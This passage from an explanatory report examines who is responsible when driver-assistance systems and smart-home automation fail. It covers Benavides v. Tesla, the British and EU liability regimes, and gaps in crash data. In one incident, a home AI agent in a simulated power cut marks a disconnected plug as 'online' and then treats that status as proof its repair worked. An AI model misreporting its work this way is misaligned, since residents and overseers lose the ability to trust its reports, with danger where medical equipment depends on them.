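George and colleagues expected people to feel more responsible when they took over more often or steered further from the software's planned path, but confirmed neither link. They confirmed only one of the 15 links they predicted between ratings and behaviour: drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Contrary to their prediction, people who responded more slowly tended to report more control.

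The study is small, and George and colleagues present it mainly as a test of their method. If nearly everyone feels responsible, there is also little variation in that feeling for behaviour to explain. Still, telling drivers they were responsible appears to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system made the job hard.

That is a reason for caution about warnings in manuals and on screens. A carmaker can probably make drivers feel responsible with a sentence or two, but this doesn't give them more time or ability to prevent a crash. Comments from participants suggest that the software's behavior can also weaken the feeling. One felt less responsible when the software seemed to force the car into a move, and another when it drove so independently that there was nothing to do.

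### Three incidents

In San Antonio, a driver using BlueCruise kept looking at the car's screen, and neither he nor the car braked before it hit a stopped Honda.

There is no real accountability gap here. The driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds, so he passes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test of a real chance to intervene, and he deserves some blame. Ford can reasonably be asked to answer for choosing a monitor that a brief glance at the road could reset. The danger is that people will be reluctant to blame anyone but the driver, as the experiments on blame would predict. De Jong's worry about dividing blame into portions seems misplaced here, because blame isn't a fixed sum. If two people leave a gate open and a child gets out, each may be fully to blame. Likewise, the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce Ford's blame.

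In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were not active, and the car drove past the bus.

The incident created a risk of harm, but nobody was hurt. Even if a child had been hit, there would have been no true accountability gap. Waymo chose the question, trained the worker and let a single answer send the car forward, so the answer to nearly all of Nyholm's questions is Waymo. Whether the worker also deserves blame depends on why they gave the wrong answer, which is still unknown. If the question was confusing, blaming only the worker, who was hundreds of miles away, would make them a moral crumple zone. The main thing still missing is an explanation, because Waymo has withheld its internal manuals for remote assistance.

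In the simulated power cut, a home agent changed a disconnected plug's status to "online" and then took that status as proof that its repair had worked.

This case comes closest to a true accountability gap. If it had happened in a real house, to a plug that powered a breathing machine, the resident would have seen "online" and had no reason to check. The company that trained the language model would not have known about the house, and the volunteers who write Home Assistant would not have chosen the agent. Whoever connected the agent to Home Assistant would have given it permission to write to the status channel, perhaps without realising what it could do with that permission. If all of them had taken reasonable care, the first such accident might have been nobody's fault.

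A second such failure would be harder to excuse, because Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez have now published the first and the precaution against it is simple. A company that today sold a home agent with that permission for use around medical equipment would be like Königs's careless engineer. A hobbyist who set up the agent for a sick parent would have a much better excuse, since few people read research papers before connecting a plug.

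## How the law assigns responsibility

A court has to decide who pays for a crash, even though philosophers can leave open whether anyone deserves blame for it. The driver, the carmaker or an insurer may be liable. If a smart home device fails, liability may fall on its maker, the company that runs its servers, or the resident.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

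According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe while McGee was reaching for the phone, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert. The car was then some 46 metres from the Tahoe and would have needed about 55 metres to stop, even with instant hard braking.

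McGee admitted that he would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. At his speed, 1,000 feet took 11 seconds to cover. He told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down". He knew that he had to watch the road and that Autopilot would not stop for signs, but he said he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla had good reason to know that the driver was misusing Autopilot. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out because he had ignored its warnings to pay attention. He could get it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then into Drive, and he often did. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

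Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the judge dismissed two of their claims but let them go to trial on two others, that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. A product fails one if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It fails the other if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said that the car should have had three more features:

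- a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

One of their experts also thought a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla called this speculation, but the judge left the question to the jury.

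### How $329 million became $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, for a total of $329 million. Tesla owes only its own share of the losses:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides Tesla's compensatory damages into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With punitive damages, Tesla owes about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025).

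In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* quotes the company as saying that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have kept him from accelerating.

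The plaintiffs argue that Tesla sold a system that encouraged the driver's inattention. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him switch it on when he was on neither. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, says Tesla put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

The Chamber of Commerce objects that none of the three missing features was standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a product is judged by what was technically possible when it was made. It also warns that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause more needless stops. The objection is fair for the braking but weaker for the other two features, which General Motors had sold since 2017 as part of Super Cruise. That system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. With it, McGee would have had to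 drive this road by hand. He might still have dropped his phone, but he would have had less reason to think the car would drive safely without his attention.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limited government, argues that Tesla met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was not mainly at fault. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash.

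Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million, well above the $200 million awarded. But Tesla (2025) argues that the cap should be based only on the part of the compensatory damages it has to pay, and that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

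| If the appeals court... | Tesla pays about |
|---|---|
| Upholds everything | $243 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $170 million |
| Limits them to Tesla's share | $85 million |
| Removes them | $43 million |
| Rules that Tesla is not liable | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. Whatever it decides, the case will have more influence than most because few others produce a ruling. Tesla has settled many suits over its driver assistance before trial, including another over an Autopilot death in September 2026, which Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported.

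### Britain and the European Union

Dividing fault between a driver and a carmaker makes sense when both had some control. It works badly for a car that drives itself while its owner reads a book, because the owner has done nothing that a jury could call careless.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car's driving. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person in the driving seat who could be asked to take over. While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the car issues a proper request. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the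 trip.

The regulator can fine the company, withdraw the car's authorisation or require the company to fix a problem. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime. Under an earlier law, from 2018, if a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The scheme is not fully in force. In June 2025, the government said it planned to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Even when complete, it will not help Level 2 drivers. McGee would have been legally responsible for his driving in Britain too, because Autopilot could not have been authorised as self-driving.

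The European Union has instead used the law on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A carmaker can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

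The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But if she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely.

The directive would have divided the losses differently in a case like Benavides. A driver's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured bystander, so if a court found the car defective, Tesla could owe the victims all their losses instead of 33%. Tesla could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The total would probably still be far smaller than in Florida, because European courts award less for injuries and rarely award punitive damages.

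EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. If a country misses that deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

| | US courts, as in Benavides | Britain's 2024 Act and 2018 law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any car, including Level 2 | Only cars authorised to drive themselves | Any product, including software |
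| What a victim must show | Usually a defect or carelessness that caused the harm | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | A defect that caused the harm |
| Who pays the victim | In Florida, each party pays its share | The car's insurer | The manufacturer, in full, even if a driver was also at fault |

Britain's approach is the easiest for victims because they don't have to investigate the software, but it relies heavily on the government to authorise the right cars and monitor them afterwards. The EU directive covers far more products, including driver assistance and thermostats, but a victim may need years in court to prove a defect.

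### Who gets the ticket?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn. California's traffic rules were written for human drivers, so the officers could not issue a ticket and could only contact the company.

A state law that took effect on July 1, 2026 lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car with no human driver breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. If a safety driver is behind the wheel, the police can still ticket that person.

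The notice is not an ordinary fine, and a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company of Waymo's size. The department has much more power over the company through its control of permits. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, which cost the company far more than any ticket.

Texas traffic law already treated the owner of an automated driving system as the driver, so police in Austin could cite Waymo for passing school buses in 2025.

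### When nobody has the data

All these rules depend on knowing what the car did. In Benavides, Tesla said it could not find some of the crash data. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer, but most victims can't afford that kind of expert. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not withheld the data deliberately, according to Fortune.

The fatal BlueCruise crashes show how easily evidence can go missing, even when a federal agency is looking for it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on a forum that Ford staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

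In San Antonio, the computer that ran BlueCruise recorded nothing about the crash. It should have saved pictures of the road and shown whether the car had detected the stopped Honda. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB could not establish why the recording failed. The car's continuous data feed to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact, though other data the car sent included the last two alerts the driver received for looking away.

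Investigators got much of what they needed from the car's other computers, but only with Ford's help and special tools. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

US rules do not require cars to record data about automated driving features. Almost all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking just before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but added no requirement for data about automated driving. It planned to consider one, then dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems.

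The NTSB first asked for better data in 2017. In 2026, it closed those requests as unsatisfactorily answered and made two new ones to NHTSA, which the NTSB set out in its letters of April 14:

- New cars with Level 2 systems should automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that it has to report.
- They should record whether the system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave, and any faults in it or in related safety features.

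It also wants changes in driver monitoring, speed limits and automatic braking. The two data requests would probably help courts the most, because the data would help show whether a driver had ignored a warning or never received one.

### A crash database with uneven reporting

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, though they can report only the crashes they know about.

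By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most of their crashes, and 83% of its reports came from these notifications. Ford's system was not designed to do this and did not notify the company even when an airbag went off. It may have been the first source for only two of Ford's reports.

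Tesla's crash total can't be compared directly with Ford's, partly because Teslas probably cover more miles with driver assistance on. A company that installs a better crash-reporting system will also look worse in the database, which gives other companies a reason not to install one unless NHTSA requires it.

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of its crash reports. Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

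Electrek has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, time and type of car, with news reports. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla Model Y crossed the grass median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit an SUV head-on, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and news reports did not mention driver assistance. But Tesla had told NHTSA that its system was "Verified Engaged", according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). By November, the investigation had identified three more fatal crashes, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

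A match like this doesn't show that the software caused the crash. It shows only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the driver may have switched it off or overridden it. But a family that has seen only the police report may not know there is anything to ask Tesla about.

### The case for confidentiality

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the redacted information. Tesla asked the judge to keep it confidential, arguing that competitors could use it to work out how well each version of Tesla's software performs and how many crashes each was involved in. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* describes the filing, and The Drive quotes Tesla's warning of "financial and economic harm".

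In 2026, the judge largely agreed. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), she ruled that software versions and crash descriptions were confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla's ability to compete. But she was not persuaded that releasing information about the operational design domain would do any harm.

Tesla's concern is valid, because a rival could learn, without paying for the testing, which problems Tesla had solved. But drivers and safety researchers also want to know which versions crash more. NHTSA has the full reports and can investigate, so there is still some oversight of Tesla, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether NHTSA is doing its job.

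Europe is not always more open. The Dutch regulator's file on its approval of Tesla's driver assistance is also sealed, according to Popa.

A compromise would be to release a short factual account of each crash, including whether the system was on and what warnings it gave, while keeping details of the software's design confidential. Other carmakers already publish descriptions of their crashes. In a lawsuit, a judge can also order a company to show documents to the other side on condition that they stay secret.

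### Rules for smart homes

No agency collects reports on home controllers the way NHTSA does for driver assistance. Instead, several general laws cover parts of the problem.

In the United States, companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall, as it did with the Nest smoke alarm. No general federal security standard covers household devices, though California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices since 2024 and requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates.

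The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. From December 11, 2027, makers of most products with a data connection must design them securely, fix weaknesses and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have also had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. The Act sets stricter checks for some products, including smart locks, security cameras and voice assistants. It also covers the remote servers a device needs to work and requires makers to protect essential functions even after a security incident. It leaves out cars, which have their own security rules.

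The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand, oversee and stop them. But cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so these duties apply to them only if the European Commission writes similar ones into those rules.

The duties don't apply to most home devices either. A home controller would usually count as high-risk only if it were a safety component, such as the flame cut-off in a gas boiler, of a product that needs an independent safety check. An ordinary thermostat or a home agent that switches lights would not. The duties for products with such safety components were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

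The EU's product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. The volunteers who write Home Assistant would therefore not be liable if an agent marked a dead plug as "online", but a company that sold a home hub with the same software could be.

The law is less clear about devices that work as designed but help an abusive partner. Someone who uses a car's app to stalk a former partner may be committing a crime. Suing the carmaker is harder, because the app did what it was built to do. The EU directive gives victims some basis for a claim, since courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, and medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage.

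### Why so few home claims reach court

Most smart home failures cause small losses. An owner with $600 worth of spoiled food in a freezer has no reason to sue if a lawyer and a technical expert would cost $20,000. When the damage is large, home insurance often pays, which leaves the owner little reason to sue. The insurer can sue the device maker in the owner's place, but it has to weigh the same costs.

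American companies' terms of service can also keep claims out of court. In January 2016, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners' houses cold. The *New York Times* reported that Nest's terms required customers to take disputes to private arbitration and barred them from joining a class action, in which many people with small losses sue together.

The evidence is usually on the company's servers. A resident may know only that the house was cold when she got home.

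### A frozen pipe in Minnesota and in Europe

Suppose a family goes away for a week in January. Their thermostat depends on its maker's server, which fails on the first night. The boiler stays off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $30,000 of damage.

In Minnesota, the family would probably start with their home insurer. Many policies cover frozen pipes only if the owners took reasonable care to keep the heating on, so the insurer may ask why nobody checked the house. If it pays, it can try to recover the money from the thermostat's maker.

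The maker's terms of service may require a claim to go to arbitration or limit the damages. A court may also have to decide whether a failed server counts as a product or a service. American courts can hold a maker liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but they have often treated online services differently. If the court decides that the server was a service, the claimant will have to show that the company ran it carelessly.

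If the family succeeds, the jury will divide the fault. If it assigns 40% to the family for leaving the house unchecked and 60% to the maker, the family would receive 60% of $30,000, or $18,000, before legal costs. If the jury reversed those shares, the family would receive nothing, because Minnesota bars a claim by anyone who is more at fault than the company they are suing.

Suppose the same thing happens in an EU country that has adopted the new directive, and the maker put the thermostat on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats a digital service as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The family therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone ran the server carelessly, and the terms of service can't exclude the maker's liability.

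The family still has to show that the thermostat was defective and that the defect caused the pipe to burst, but the court can order the maker to produce its server logs. A judge could reduce the award because nobody checked the house, so the family might recover 60% of their loss in this case too. They would have a better chance of winning an award, though.

If the thermostat had gone on the market a month earlier, the old law would apply, and it is much less clear whether that law covers software or a remote server. Old thermostats will stay on people's walls for years, so many claims will still fall under the old law.

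In both places, the maker might reply that the family's internet connection had failed. That would defeat a claim based only on the server. But the family could argue that a thermostat should keep a house above freezing without a connection. Simple frost thermostats have done this for decades, so the maker would struggle to argue that the technology was unavailable or too expensive.
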